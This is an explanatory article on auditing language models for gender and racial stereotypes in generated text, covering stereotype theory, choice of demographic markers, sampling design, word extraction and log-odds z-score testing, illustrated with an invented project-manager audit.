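# Detecting gendered and racialised descriptive words and roles in language model outputs

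## Stereotypes, descriptive words and roles

A language model is a program that writes text in answer to a written request, or prompt. Many people use them to draft letters, stories and other texts about people, and a model may describe someone differently depending on the gender or race that the prompt signals. Researchers look for this by asking a model for the same text many times while changing only the demographic marker. This marker is the part of the prompt that signals a group, and it can be a label, a name, a pronoun or a dialect. Prompts that differ only in the marker are matched prompts, and each complete text that the model returns is a response. The researchers then count the words and roles that the model gives each group.

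Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for a reference letter for Kelly, "a 22 year old female student at UCLA", and another for Joseph, a male student of the same age at the same university. In the paragraph they print about Kelly, ChatGPT praised her "interpersonal skills" and called her an "engaged participant" and a "well-liked member" of the academic community. In the paragraph about Joseph, it mentioned "leadership skills" and engineering-related clubs, and called him a "natural leader" and a "role model".

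An analyst would count the descriptors and roles in these letters. Descriptors are words that attribute a trait, look or ability to a person, such as "well-liked". Roles are what a person does or is in the text. Kelly is a participant and a member, while Joseph is a leader. But one pair of letters is weak evidence about ChatGPT. Wan and colleagues chose one paragraph from each letter, the two paragraphs cover different parts of student life, and ChatGPT also credited Joseph with volunteering and working in diverse teams.

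### Stereotypes and social roles

Psychologists usually define stereotypes as beliefs. *Urban Middle School Students' Stereotypes at the Intersection of Sexual Orientation, Ethnicity* (Ghavami and Peplau, 2017) uses a standard wording, "beliefs about the attributes that characterize members of a social group". Researchers who study language models cannot observe beliefs, so they work with associations in text, and some of them define stereotypes more narrowly. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), a study of how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imagined people, defines a stereotype as a trait that earlier research has documented as broadly associated with a group, in a way that reinforces existing social hierarchies. The narrower definition suits model outputs better because any two large sets of text differ in many words, and most of those differences don't correspond to anything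 people believe about the groups.

According to social role theory, stereotypes form when people see members of a group in some roles more often than in others and infer that the group has the traits those roles require. If people more often see women looking after children, they conclude that women are warm. Koenig and Eagly, in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content*, define a role as the set of expectations attached to a social position in a particular setting. For example, a teacher has many obligations in school but hardly any, as a teacher, when visiting another city.

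To test this, Koenig and Eagly asked people which occupations various groups are overrepresented in, and separately collected ratings of the groups and of the occupations. The traits that raters saw in a group's typical occupations strongly predicted the traits they saw in the group. In another experiment, they described groups as holding different roles in the future, and participants' expectations of those groups matched the future roles more closely than the current stereotypes.

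Descriptors and roles are hard to separate because a story that makes a woman a nurse already implies that she is caring, even without the adjective. An analyst who counts only adjectives will therefore miss part of the pattern. Stereotypes can also rest on accurate beliefs. Koenig and Eagly found that people's beliefs about typical occupations generally matched US labour statistics, though they note that stereotypes still bias judgments of individuals who do not fit them. A model may likewise have learned the correct proportion of nurses who are women, but that proportion is not evidence of whether a particular student can lead a team.

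### Agentic and communal language

Research on gender stereotypes sorts most traits along two dimensions. Agentic words, such as "decisive", present a person as assertive, leading or initiating. Communal words, such as "supportive", present a person as caring, helping or agreeable. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, trace the association of women with communal traits to the division of labour, in which women have done most of the caring at home and have worked more often in service occupations. Both kinds of language are complimentary, but according to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Sexism and Stereotypes*, people regard communal traits as nice without granting them power or status. Wan and colleagues cite research by Madera and others in which agentic wording made candidates seem more hirable.

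Hentschel and colleagues divide agency into assertiveness, independence, instrumental competence (roughly, getting things done) and leadership competence, and they divide communality into concern for others, sociability and emotional sensitivity. They asked 628 US adults, recruited online, to rate men, women or themselves. Raters of both sexes still described women as more communal than men. Men generally rated women as less agentic, while women rated women as less assertive than men but equally independent and competent as leaders. Neither group of raters saw a difference between men and women in instrumental competence.

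A single "agentic" score can therefore hide a remaining stereotype. If a model describes women as just as capable as men but less assertive, an analyst who pools words about ability with words about assertiveness may find little difference between the genders. Individual words are also difficult to classify. Wan and colleagues give "exceptional" as an example of an agentic descriptor, but ChatGPT used it twice in the paragraph about Kelly, once for her academic performance and once for her teamwork.

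### Marked and unmarked groups

Linguists call a form marked when it carries something extra. The English plural is marked because it usually takes an -s, and the singular is unmarked. Cheng and colleagues describe how later scholars applied the idea to people. An unmarked group is one that a culture treats as the default and seldom labels. In US texts, writers typically mention a person's race only if that person is not White, and "man" has long served as the default for gender.

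Reporting bias is the tendency to leave out what seems obvious and mention what seems unusual. It explains why "green banana" tends to be more frequent in text than "yellow banana". *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) gives an example from two photo captions. One annotator described a white girl as "a little girl", while another wrote "an Asian girl", presumably because the first girl's whiteness seemed too obvious to mention. In a corpus of 20 billion words of online news, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez found that "Asian" modified about 13 in every 10,000 uses of "woman", but fewer than 5 in every 10,000 uses of "man". Of the six racial descriptors they checked, only "white" modified "man" more often than "woman".

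Markedness affects how researchers can interpret their own prompts. Writers usually leave whiteness and maleness unstated, so a model trained on their text may well describe a white woman when asked to describe "a woman". For the same reason, "a white man" is a more unusual phrase than "an Asian woman", even though the two prompts have the same structure. Cheng and colleagues account for this by treating White people and men as the baseline and looking for the words that distinguish every other group from it.

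### Favourable words

Stereotypes do not have to be insulting. Cheng and colleagues asked models for personas, each describing one imagined member of a group, and found that "strength" and "resilience" distinguished Black women from the unmarked groups. None of the main distinguishing words in the study scored as negative on an automatic measure of sentiment. Cheng and colleagues see harm in the repetition, because giving the same quality to one Black woman after another reduces them to a single story in which hardship is normal. They also cite research linking the "Strong Black Woman" ideal to psychological distress and poor health. W. W. Norton similarly says that the "model minority" stereotype, the belief that Asian Americans are hard-working and clever, brings academic and social pressures.

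Favourable stereotypes also attract less suspicion. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, gave 52 students an invented news article reporting either that Black people were better athletes than White people or that they were less intelligent. Of those who read about athletics, 44.4% said the article contained bias, compared with 73.9% of those who read about intelligence. In a later experiment, students rated on a nine-point scale how far nature explains differences between Black and White people. Readers of the athletics article averaged 6.04, compared with 4.88 for readers of the intelligence article and 5.05 for readers of a neutral one. The samples were small and the experiments tested only one favourable stereotype, so the figures may not carry over to words such as "resilient" or "warm". They are still a good reason not to rely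 on sentiment scores, which cannot show whether different groups receive different compliments.

### Race and gender in combination

A researcher who studies gender and race separately cannot add the results together. In a 2013 study, Ghavami and Peplau asked American undergraduates to list the attributes of groups defined by race, by gender or by both. The table gives a selection from the lists that W. W. Norton reproduces.

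| Group | No gender stated | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | intelligent, bad drivers, good at math | intelligent, short, nerdy | intelligent, quiet, short |
| Black | criminals, athletic, loud | athletic, quick to anger, tall | have an attitude, loud, confident |
| Latine | poor, have many children, uneducated | macho, poor, day laborers | feisty, curvy, good cooks |
| Middle Eastern | terrorists, dark-skinned, oppress women | bearded, terrorists, sexist | quiet, religious, oppressed |
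| White | high status, rich, intelligent | rich, tall, assertive | arrogant, blond, attractive |

When the researchers did not state a gender, the students' answers resembled those for the men of each group, and when they did not state a race, the answers resembled those for White people. According to Ghavami and Peplau's summary of the study, students described "women" as gentle, soft and emotional and "African Americans" as lazy, criminal and uneducated, but they described African American women as assertive, loud and unfeminine. Someone counting agentic words might therefore treat "assertive" in a text about a woman as a departure from stereotype, although the word may be stereotypical if the woman is Black.

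No single category always dominates. Ghavami and Peplau (2017) had 1,757 middle school students rate invented profiles of other students. Ethnicity affected the ratings of intelligence, while gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation all affected the ratings of aggression. In *Intersectional stereotypes*, Gans, Bergstrom and colleagues (2026) asked 525 participants for words associated with women of different ages and races, and found that the stereotypes tended to reflect the more distinctive identity. Old White women shared more stereotypes with old people than with White people, as one would expect if whiteness is treated as the default.

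The choice of measure can also change the answer. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. In one embedding trained on web text, 59% of trait words lay closest to White men and 5% to Black women. In another, from the language model BERT, 61% lay closest to White women. White groups held the majority of traits in all six versions the researchers tried, so the racial finding looks robust, but the finding that men dominate does not.

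### From a difference to a learned stereotype

Most studies of model responses follow the same five steps.

1. Vary the marker. The researcher writes matched prompts that differ only in the label, name, pronoun or dialect.
2. Sample. A model can word its answer differently each time, so the researcher collects many responses to every prompt. Cheng and colleagues took 15 responses to each of 6 prompts for 15 groups and two models, 2,700 personas in all.
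3. Extract the descriptors and roles, either by collecting every word or by looking for words on a prepared list.
4. Compare how often each group receives them.
5. Interpret the differences that remain.

A difference in the words or roles a model gives to different groups is good evidence of a learned stereotype when it exceeds the variation within one group, recurs across prompt wordings, matches a documented stereotype, and was not requested in the prompt.

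Two letters about Kelly would also differ from each other, so a difference between letters about Kelly and Joseph means little unless it is larger than the differences among letters about Kelly. Significance tests check for this. Rewording the prompt checks whether the result depends on one phrase. Cheng and colleagues varied the wording and length of their prompts and found no significant differences in the top words. The letters quoted above echo a familiar stereotype, and the prompts requested neither a leader nor a well-liked member, but a single pair of letters cannot show that the difference exceeds ordinary variation or that it would persist if the prompt were reworded.

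Matching a difference to a documented stereotype leaves more room for judgment. The literature on stereotypes is so large that a researcher who starts from a surprising word can often find a precedent for it. For example, the lists that W. W. Norton prints include "small build/petite" under White women. In the models' personas, "petite" set Asian women apart, and Cheng and colleagues supported their reading with scholarship on Western media rather than those lists. A match is more convincing when the researcher names the list of stereotypes before counting words.

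How much of the wording comes from the prompt depends on the task. "Her" and "she" rank high among the words that distinguish personas of women because of grammar. A prompt such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" also calls for some mention of being Asian, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that every persona in their data began from an explicit label. A request for a reference letter doesn't call for such descriptions, so a gap in leadership words is harder to attribute to the prompt.

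Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez object that most work in the field equates bias with stereotypes, which they consider too narrow. They use "bias" for any systematic difference in a model's behaviour between groups, harmful or not, and treat it as a symptom of a perspective that the model encodes. Their tests of six models showed signs of reporting bias about marginalised identities, most strikingly for Asian women. A model can mention race more readily for women than for men without attributing any trait to them, so a search for stereotyped descriptors would miss the difference. The wider definition covers such cases without requiring a match to a documented stereotype. Researchers who adopt it must still rule out chance, a quirk of wording and a request in the prompt, and they need a separate argument about which differences do harm.

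## Collecting responses to matched prompts

Counting words can separate a stereotype from chance or a quirk of wording only if the researcher has collected suitable responses. This involves choosing a marker of gender or race, deciding how many prompts and repeats to use, and turning the responses into a list of descriptors and roles. A mistake at any of these steps can create a difference between groups that has nothing to do with stereotypes.

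### Choosing a demographic marker

Ideally, a marker would change the group and nothing else. No available marker does this perfectly.

An explicit label, such as "a Hispanic woman", identifies the group most clearly, but it also makes the model more likely to discuss identity. Labels are unusual in everyday requests too. Someone who wants a reference letter will normally give the candidate's name but seldom their race.

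Prompts that use names to signal race and gender are closer to ordinary use. Researchers took the idea from field experiments in which employers received equivalent applications under different names. However, names also signal social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgments of 1,000 names from 11,530 US respondents. On average, respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names. In one of the five surveys, respondents were also told what degree the person held. They still placed people with Black names in a lower social class, although the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university. Stating a job or qualification in the prompt will therefore probably weaken the class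 signal without removing it.

How strongly a name signals class can depend on the model. In *AgentFairBench*, a test of hiring, lending and medical decisions, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers and four language models what 30 names suggested to them. The volunteers read Black names as lower status in 56% of ratings and White names in none. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while another rated none of them that way. The same list of names may therefore mix race with class in tests of one model and hardly at all in tests of another. The volunteers also read Hispanic names as foreign-born in 95% of ratings, so Morla and colleagues do not interpret their results for those names as effects of race.

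Names can also suggest age and religion. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives the example of Sameer, which signals a Hindu identity in some communities and a Muslim one in others. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023), Elder and Hayes had people rate 336 American first names on 26 social and personal characteristics and found that ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender.

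Some differences between names affect only language models, which split text into tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and tend to split rare names into more pieces. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that White names and men's names were more likely than others to form a single token. They then put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers misled the model for each name. The patterns differed by race among names of the same gender and token length, and by token length among names of the same race and gender. The clearest results came from BERT, a much older model than those people use today. More recently, *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) measured how far swapping names shifted the output of document-search models. Differences in frequency and token count did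 not significantly predict the size of the shift, but a change of gender did. Search models don't write profiles, however, so matching names on frequency is still a sensible precaution.

In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) object more generally to treating names as a proxy for identity. They cite an evaluation in which tools that infer gender or race from names had overall error rates between 4.6% and 86%. An audit of a language model avoids part of this problem because the researcher invents the person and only needs to know what the model associates with the name. But Black and White parents in the United States choose many of the same names, so an audit that relies on distinctive names such as Lakisha and Jamal leaves out many Black people. First names also cannot reliably mark someone as nonbinary.

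Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing names that people have already rated. *Validated Names Selection*, an online tool, offers 600 names with ratings of perceived race, citizenship, income and education. Researchers can also ask the audited model which group it associates with each name, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did before studying résumé screening.

Changing only the pronoun in a prompt gives the cleanest contrast available for a study of gender alone. "Describe a project manager and her work" differs from the version with "his" by one word, and neither version suggests a race, class or age. Pronouns can't be used to study race, and "their" may mean either that the person is nonbinary or that the writer hasn't specified a gender.

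Using dialect to signal race changes the wording of the whole request. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "I have had unexplained weight loss" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss" in African American Vernacular English. A model might respond differently because it associates the dialect with Black speakers, or because the sentence seems informal or contains unfamiliar grammar. Dialect is also an imperfect sign of race, since many Black Americans don't speak this variety and some other people do.

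Tonneau and colleagues tested whether markers such as names, explicit labels and dialect are interchangeable. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and measured how each marker changed the answer compared with the same request without a marker. They then correlated these changes across requests. Different lists of names for the same race produced almost identical changes, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and explicit labels, and only about 0.49 between dialect and the other markers. The kind of marker mattered more than the group. Changes produced by Black and White versions of the same kind of marker had a correlation of about 0.98, compared with 0.66 for different kinds of marker for the same group.

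The answers in that study were yes, no or a sum of money, so the figures may not apply to descriptive text. They still make it risky to generalise from a single marker. A study that uses only names can show how a model responds to those names, but a claim about how it treats Black people in general needs at least one other kind of marker.

### Names and labels in persona prompts

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared markers in self-descriptions and social media bios that five models wrote as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. The prompts identified the group by a label such as "a Hispanic woman", by formal categories ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or by a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

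The researchers also varied how the model took on the role. Some prompts began "You are", others asked the model to "think of" such a person, and others contained an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about itself. This gave nine types of prompt, each with two phrasings. For each of the two writing tasks, they collected 100 responses for every combination of group, type and phrasing, or 27,000 per model. The name prompts used ten surnames per racial group, with ten responses for each surname.

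Lutz and colleagues then counted each group's marked words, meaning words significantly more common in its texts than in those of the unmarked groups. The table shows how the average count changed when they replaced a label with a name, or "You are" with an interview. All ten reductions were statistically significant.

| Model | Name instead of label | Interview instead of "You are" |
|---|---|---|
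| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9 | −15.3 |

Switching between the two phrasings changed the count by less than two words in every model. Lutz and colleagues also measured the share of self-descriptions containing words tied to four stereotypes, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "faith" for Middle Eastern ones. Names and interviews each lowered the share for all four stereotypes in all five models.

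Lutz and colleagues conclude that names and interviews can reduce stereotyping, but names may simply signal the group less clearly. The models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. A text about a Parisian will contain fewer stereotypes of Black Americans whether or not the model has learned them. The name prompts also pooled ten surnames, while the label prompts repeated one phrase, so the vocabulary in responses to names may have varied more for that reason. When the researchers analysed each surname separately, their measure of how varied the responses were gave similar results, but they report no such check for marked words.

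The interview results for Gemma-3-27B need particular caution. The model abandoned its role in up to 100% of responses for some combinations of prompt and group, most notably in interviews with nonbinary personas. Lutz and colleagues removed those responses, and fewer words can reach statistical significance in a smaller sample.

Label prompts can produce behaviour that names do not. When English prompts used an explicit label to ask OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were not in English. When the prompts used surnames instead, almost all were in English. An auditor who finds many words about heritage with label prompts should therefore repeat the test with names before concluding that the model would use those words without a label.

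### Sampling the responses

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, while at one it samples from the probabilities it has calculated. Morla and colleagues sent each hiring prompt to Llama 3.1 8B twice. The model gave the candidate the same score 98% of the time at a temperature of zero and 27% of the time at one. Scores sometimes differed at zero because computers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences can change the result.

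A temperature of zero reduces noise but hides most of the range of texts that users would receive. Cheng and colleagues set the temperature to one to get more varied personas. For a study of ordinary use, the provider's default is usually the best choice. Some hosted models do not accept a temperature setting.

A fixed budget forces a trade-off between many wordings and many repeats of one wording. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average difference between two groups in the number of leadership words per response. If both groups receive the same wordings but different names, the variance of the estimate is roughly

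τ²/W + 2ν²/N + 2σ²/n

Here W is the number of wordings, N is the number of names per group and n is the number of responses per group. The variance of the group difference across wordings is τ², the variance across names within a group is ν², and the variance across repeated responses to the same prompt is σ². More repeats shrink only the σ² term. If all three variances equal 1, then 200 repeats of one wording with one name per group give a variance of 3.01. Ten wordings, ten names per group and two repeats of each combination also require 200 responses per group, but the variance falls to 0.31.

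Published studies differ in how they balance varied wording against repeated sampling. Lutz and colleagues used two phrasings and 100 responses, while Cheng and colleagues used six wordings and 15 responses. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, used the widest variety of prompts. They had GPT-4.1 write 150 requests for messages and 150 for political arguments, then collected one response to each request from each tested model for each gender of recipient. Their design cannot measure how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary, but its results do not depend on a single phrasing.

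Using several names prevents one unusual name from determining the result. Among the White names that Crabtree and colleagues tested, Richard, Robert and Mary differed significantly from the group average in perceived education. But adding names cannot correct a difference that affects the whole list. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, rotates its names so that no single one represents a group. Yet 11 of the 18 names on one of its lists fall in the highest band for mothers' education, compared with none of the 14 on the other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study set in Chile, addresses class more directly by using ten class-neutral names per gender and varying class in a separate experiment.

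Every group should receive the same length limit, because a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. Asking for a number of words or sentences is better than relying on a technical cut-off, which can end a response mid-sentence. Models follow such requests only loosely, so researchers should also compare the actual lengths. Pauli and colleagues asked for two to three sentences and confirmed that differences in length between models did not explain the differences in the models' gender gaps. If a model consistently writes more about one group, that is worth reporting as a separate finding.

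Refusals and malformed replies also belong in the data. Pauli and colleagues excluded three models from their test of political arguments because those models refused so often, so the results describe only the more compliant models. Even rare failures can matter if they are more common for one group. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Only 251 of about 248,000 replies broke the required format, but in one model's run they clustered by type of founder and by hour, so discarding them would have biased the estimate. A researcher should report the refusal rate for each group before removing any replies. Lutz and colleagues used a separate model to find refusals and replies that broke role, and its labels matched those of human annotators on all 300 responses they checked.

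Providers can change a model without changing its name. Facchini sent the same prompts to a dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, and found a significantly different pattern of bias. The advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini suspects that the provider changed the model but could not confirm it, partly because the data from the first round did not include the version that answered each request. Three of the four models from 2025 were no longer available in the same form. Researchers should therefore save the requested model name, the version that the provider reports, the date and all settings with every response. They should also send the prompts for all groups in random order. If all the women's prompts ran on Monday and all the men's on Tuesday, an overnight change to the model would look like a gender difference.

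To get a baseline for noise, the researcher collects a second batch of responses for one of the groups in exactly the same way and compares it with the first. Any difference between the two must come from something other than group membership. This baseline can be surprisingly large. One of the hosted models that Morla and colleagues tested changed its score on about two thirds of repeated identical prompts. If the second batch uses the same names, the baseline includes only the variation between repeats. New names from the same group add variation between names, which makes the comparison more demanding. The section on testing single words explains how to use the baseline in a significance test.

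The baseline also needs as many batches as the main comparison has groups. Morla and colleagues first compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. They got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for a substantial disparity. But with normally distributed noise and no group effect, the expected ratio is 2.25, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six numbers tends to be larger than the gap between two.

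### Extracting descriptors and roles

Text can be difficult to turn into counts, as this invented sentence shows: "Laura isn't afraid of hard decisions, and her supportive team calls her a decisive leader."

Tokenising here means splitting the sentence into words and punctuation. The analyst has to decide whether "isn't" is one word or two, and whether compounds such as "detail-oriented" stay whole. Lemmatising then reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "decisions" becomes "decision" and "calls" becomes "call". This pools evidence that would otherwise be spread over several spellings, but it can also merge words the analyst wants to keep apart, such as the verb in "leading a team" and the adjective in "a leading expert".

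Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. In this sentence, it labels "afraid", "hard", "supportive" and "decisive" as adjectives and "leader" as a noun, which the analyst can record as a role. Verbs such as "inspires" or "assists" are also worth recording because they often show what a person does.

Only two of the four adjectives describe Laura. To identify them, the analyst needs a parser, a program that finds the grammatical links between words. It should connect "hard" to the decisions and "supportive" to the team. A second program can work out that "her" refers to Laura, and so connect "decisive leader" to her. Without these steps, a count would attribute "supportive", a communal descriptor, to Laura instead of her team.

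Negation is the remaining problem. "Afraid" grammatically describes Laura, but it is negated. An analyst can record "not afraid" as a separate descriptor or leave it out. Counting it as "afraid" would wrongly record praise for courage as a description of timidity.

Many studies skip most of this and count every word in the text, which can also reveal words that nobody thought to look for. Cheng and colleagues did so for their personas, where the risk of counting words about someone else is smaller because each text is about one person. The method is less suitable for letters and stories in which several people appear.

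With either method, the analyst has to remove names, pronouns and group labels, which would otherwise top every list. How much to remove is a matter of judgment. Lutz and colleagues replaced the markers that a response had copied from its prompt with the word "[identity]". Related words remained, and "latina" and "african" were still among the most frequent marked words for Hispanic women and Black women. Before training a program to tell the groups apart, Cheng and colleagues removed a much longer list of words that refer to gender, race or ethnicity.

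A longer list can also remove descriptions the analyst wants to keep. Deleting every "black" also affects black hair and black jackets, and deleting the name Grace may remove a compliment. It is safest to link descriptors to people before removing the markers, because the programs use names and pronouns to make those links. The analyst should keep a separate count of what was removed, since mentioning race for some groups and not for others is also a finding. Extraction errors that affect all groups equally mostly add noise, but an error that is more common for one group can create a false difference. Checking a random sample from each group by hand, with the names hidden, helps to catch these uneven errors.

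### An invented audit

The following sections illustrate the calculations with one invented audit. A researcher wants to know whether a language model describes male and female project managers differently, so she asks it for short profiles. One prompt is: "Write a 100-word profile of Laura, a project manager, for our company website." The matched prompt replaces Laura with David.

| Part of the design | Choice in the audit |
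|---|---|
| Marker | First name, with no pronoun or title in the prompt |
| Wordings | 10, the same for both genders |
| Names | 10 women's names and 10 men's names |
| Repeats | 2 for every combination of wording and name |
| Responses | 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 per gender |
| Length | About 100 words each, so about 20,000 words per gender |
| Noise baseline | 200 more responses, using 10 other women's names |

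The researcher chooses names that are about equally common in the same generation and that US raters associate with the same race and similar levels of education and income. This removes some obvious alternative explanations but limits the audit to one racial group. The researcher runs the model at its default temperature and sends the prompts in random order on a single day. Before reading any responses, the researcher writes down which words will count as agentic and which as communal.

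None of the prompts asks for a personality trait, but the job title will still make words such as "organised" and "leads" common in all the profiles. Because the women and men in this audit have the same job, those words should be about equally common for both unless the model treats the names differently.

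## Testing single words

The invented audit produced about 20,000 words of profiles for each gender. Suppose "supportive" appears 60 times in the women's profiles and 30 times in the men's, while "decisive" appears 12 times in the women's and 30 times in the men's. Both differences match the stereotypes of communal women and agentic men. But the profiles contain about 2,000 different words, and many will be somewhat more common in one gender's profiles by chance. The researcher has to rank the words sensibly and then decide which differences chance cannot easily explain.

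### Why simple rankings mislead

The simplest ranking subtracts a word's rate in one group's texts from its rate in the other's. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, tried this on Democratic and Republican speeches about abortion in the US Senate. "To" and "and" ranked among the most Democratic words, and "the" and "of" among the most Republican. They ranked high because they are so common that even a small chance fluctuation produces a large gap, not because they are partisan.

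Odds ratios have the opposite fault, because they favour rare words. A word's odds in a group's texts are the number of times it appears divided by the number of all other words, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The odds of a Republican senator using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which fits the way Republicans framed the issue. But the ratio for "April" was higher, at 7.4. A rare word needs only a few extra uses to get a high ratio, and a word that only one group uses has an infinite ratio.

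The audit runs into both problems if the profiles also contain "the" and "bilingual" in the numbers shown here.

| Word | Uses for women | Uses for men | Difference per 1,000 words | Odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,100 | 1,030 | 3.5 | 1.07 | 1.6 |
| supportive | 60 | 30 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| decisive | 12 | 30 | −0.9 | 0.40 | −2.7 |
| bilingual | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

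Ranking words by difference puts "the" first, while ranking by odds ratio puts "bilingual" first, based on only six uses. Only the z-score, explained below, ranks "supportive" and "decisive" above both.

Many analysts try to fix the first ranking with a stop list, which deletes function words such as "the" and "of" before counting. In the Senate speeches, a stop list would also have deleted "her", even though Democrats often spoke of a woman and her right to choose. It would have moved up "Senate", another word that ranked highly only because it was frequent. For odds ratios, analysts usually ignore words below some minimum count. This removes the worst cases, but words just above the minimum then top the list.

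### The log-odds z-score

Monroe and colleagues divide each word's log odds ratio by its standard error, so that a difference counts for less when the evidence behind it is thin. They start from a simple model in which a writer picks every word independently, with fixed probabilities that may differ between groups. For any one word, the calculation needs six numbers:

- y_F and y_M, the number of times the word appears in the women's and men's texts
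- n_F and n_M, the total number of words in those texts
- α₀, the size of the prior in words
- α, the number of those α₀ words that are the word being tested

The prior is a starting assumption that both groups use words at the same rates. Formally, it is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible set of word frequencies. In practice, it works like adding α₀ words of imaginary text to each group. An informative prior gives this text realistic word frequencies, so "the" appears in it far more often than "bilingual". The analyst takes these frequencies from a larger body of text and sets each word's α to α₀ times the word's share of that text.

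The log odds ratio, δ, is then

δ = log[(y_F + α) / (n_F + α₀ − y_F − α)] − log[(y_M + α) / (n_M + α₀ − y_M − α)]

Each bracket contains the word's odds in one group, including the imaginary text. Taking logarithms makes the scale symmetrical, so a word with twice the odds for women scores about 0.69 and one with twice the odds for men scores about −0.69.

The variance of δ is approximately

Var(δ) ≈ 1/(y_F + α) + 1/(y_M + α)

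The reason is easier to see without the prior. If writers pick words independently, the count y of an uncommon word has a variance of about y. One extra use changes log y by about 1/y, so the variance of log y is about y × (1/y)², or 1/y. The two groups' texts are separate samples, so the variances of their log counts add. The full formula has two more terms for all the other words in the texts, but each is only about 1/20,000 in the audit.

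The log-odds z-score is δ divided by the square root of this variance. If a word's true frequency is the same in both groups, its z-score should fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Without a prior, "supportive" has a log odds ratio of 0.695. Its variance is 1/60 + 1/30 = 0.05, so its standard error is 0.224 and z is about 3.1. "Decisive" has a log odds ratio of −0.917 and a variance of 1/12 + 1/30 = 0.117, so z is about −2.7.

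The researcher could then add a 1,000-word prior based on the pooled profiles. "Supportive" makes up 90 of the 40,000 pooled words, so its α is 2.25, and the α for "decisive" is 1.05. The log odds ratios shrink to 0.659 and −0.868, and the z-scores become about 3.0 and −2.6. The prior has little effect because 1,000 imaginary words are few compared with 20,000 real ones.

Published studies use priors of very different sizes. In the Senate study, the prior contained 500 words per party per day. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of caste and religion in generated stories, used the full counts from all its stories combined. In *Classy words*, a notebook that explains these formulas, Kessler recommends a prior ten times the size of each group's texts. These choices give very different scores when applied to the audit with frequencies from the pooled profiles.

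| Size of the prior | z for "supportive" | z for "decisive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | −2.7 |
| 1,000 words | 3.0 | −2.6 |
| 40,000 words, the size of the pooled profiles | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| 200,000 words, ten times each gender's profiles | 1.0 | −0.8 |

The same counts can therefore score above or below 1.96, depending on the size of the prior. The imaginary text is the same for both groups and adds no random variation, so with a large prior far fewer than 5% of unaffected words will pass that cut-off. The score can still rank words, but it no longer works as an ordinary significance test. A researcher should choose the size of the prior before seeing the results and report it.

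The source of the frequencies also matters. Monroe and colleagues took theirs from Senate speeches on all topics, so nearly all the information came from texts outside the comparison. With this prior, "the", "you" and "not" dropped out of the list of top Republican words, and "alive", "infant" and "brutal" entered it. In the audit, the pooled profiles are the same texts that the researcher is comparing, so the calculation uses the data twice. Profiles of people in other jobs would be a better source.

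Cheng and colleagues used the same score for their personas, with the other texts in their dataset as the prior. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women only if its z-score was above 1.96 in two comparisons, one with personas of White people and one with personas of men. Requiring both removes some false positives, but fewer than two independent tests would. Both comparisons use the same personas of Asian women, so a word that is overrepresented in those personas by chance scores higher in both.

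### Testing 2,000 words at once

If none of the 2,000 words in the audit truly differed between the genders, about 100 of them would still pass a cut-off of 1.96. Some of those 100 would probably fit a stereotype, and a researcher who reported only these could make chance differences look like bias.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For 2,000 words, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000025, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.2. The chance of any false positive in the whole list is then at most 5%. Neither "supportive" nor "decisive" is close to meeting this threshold.

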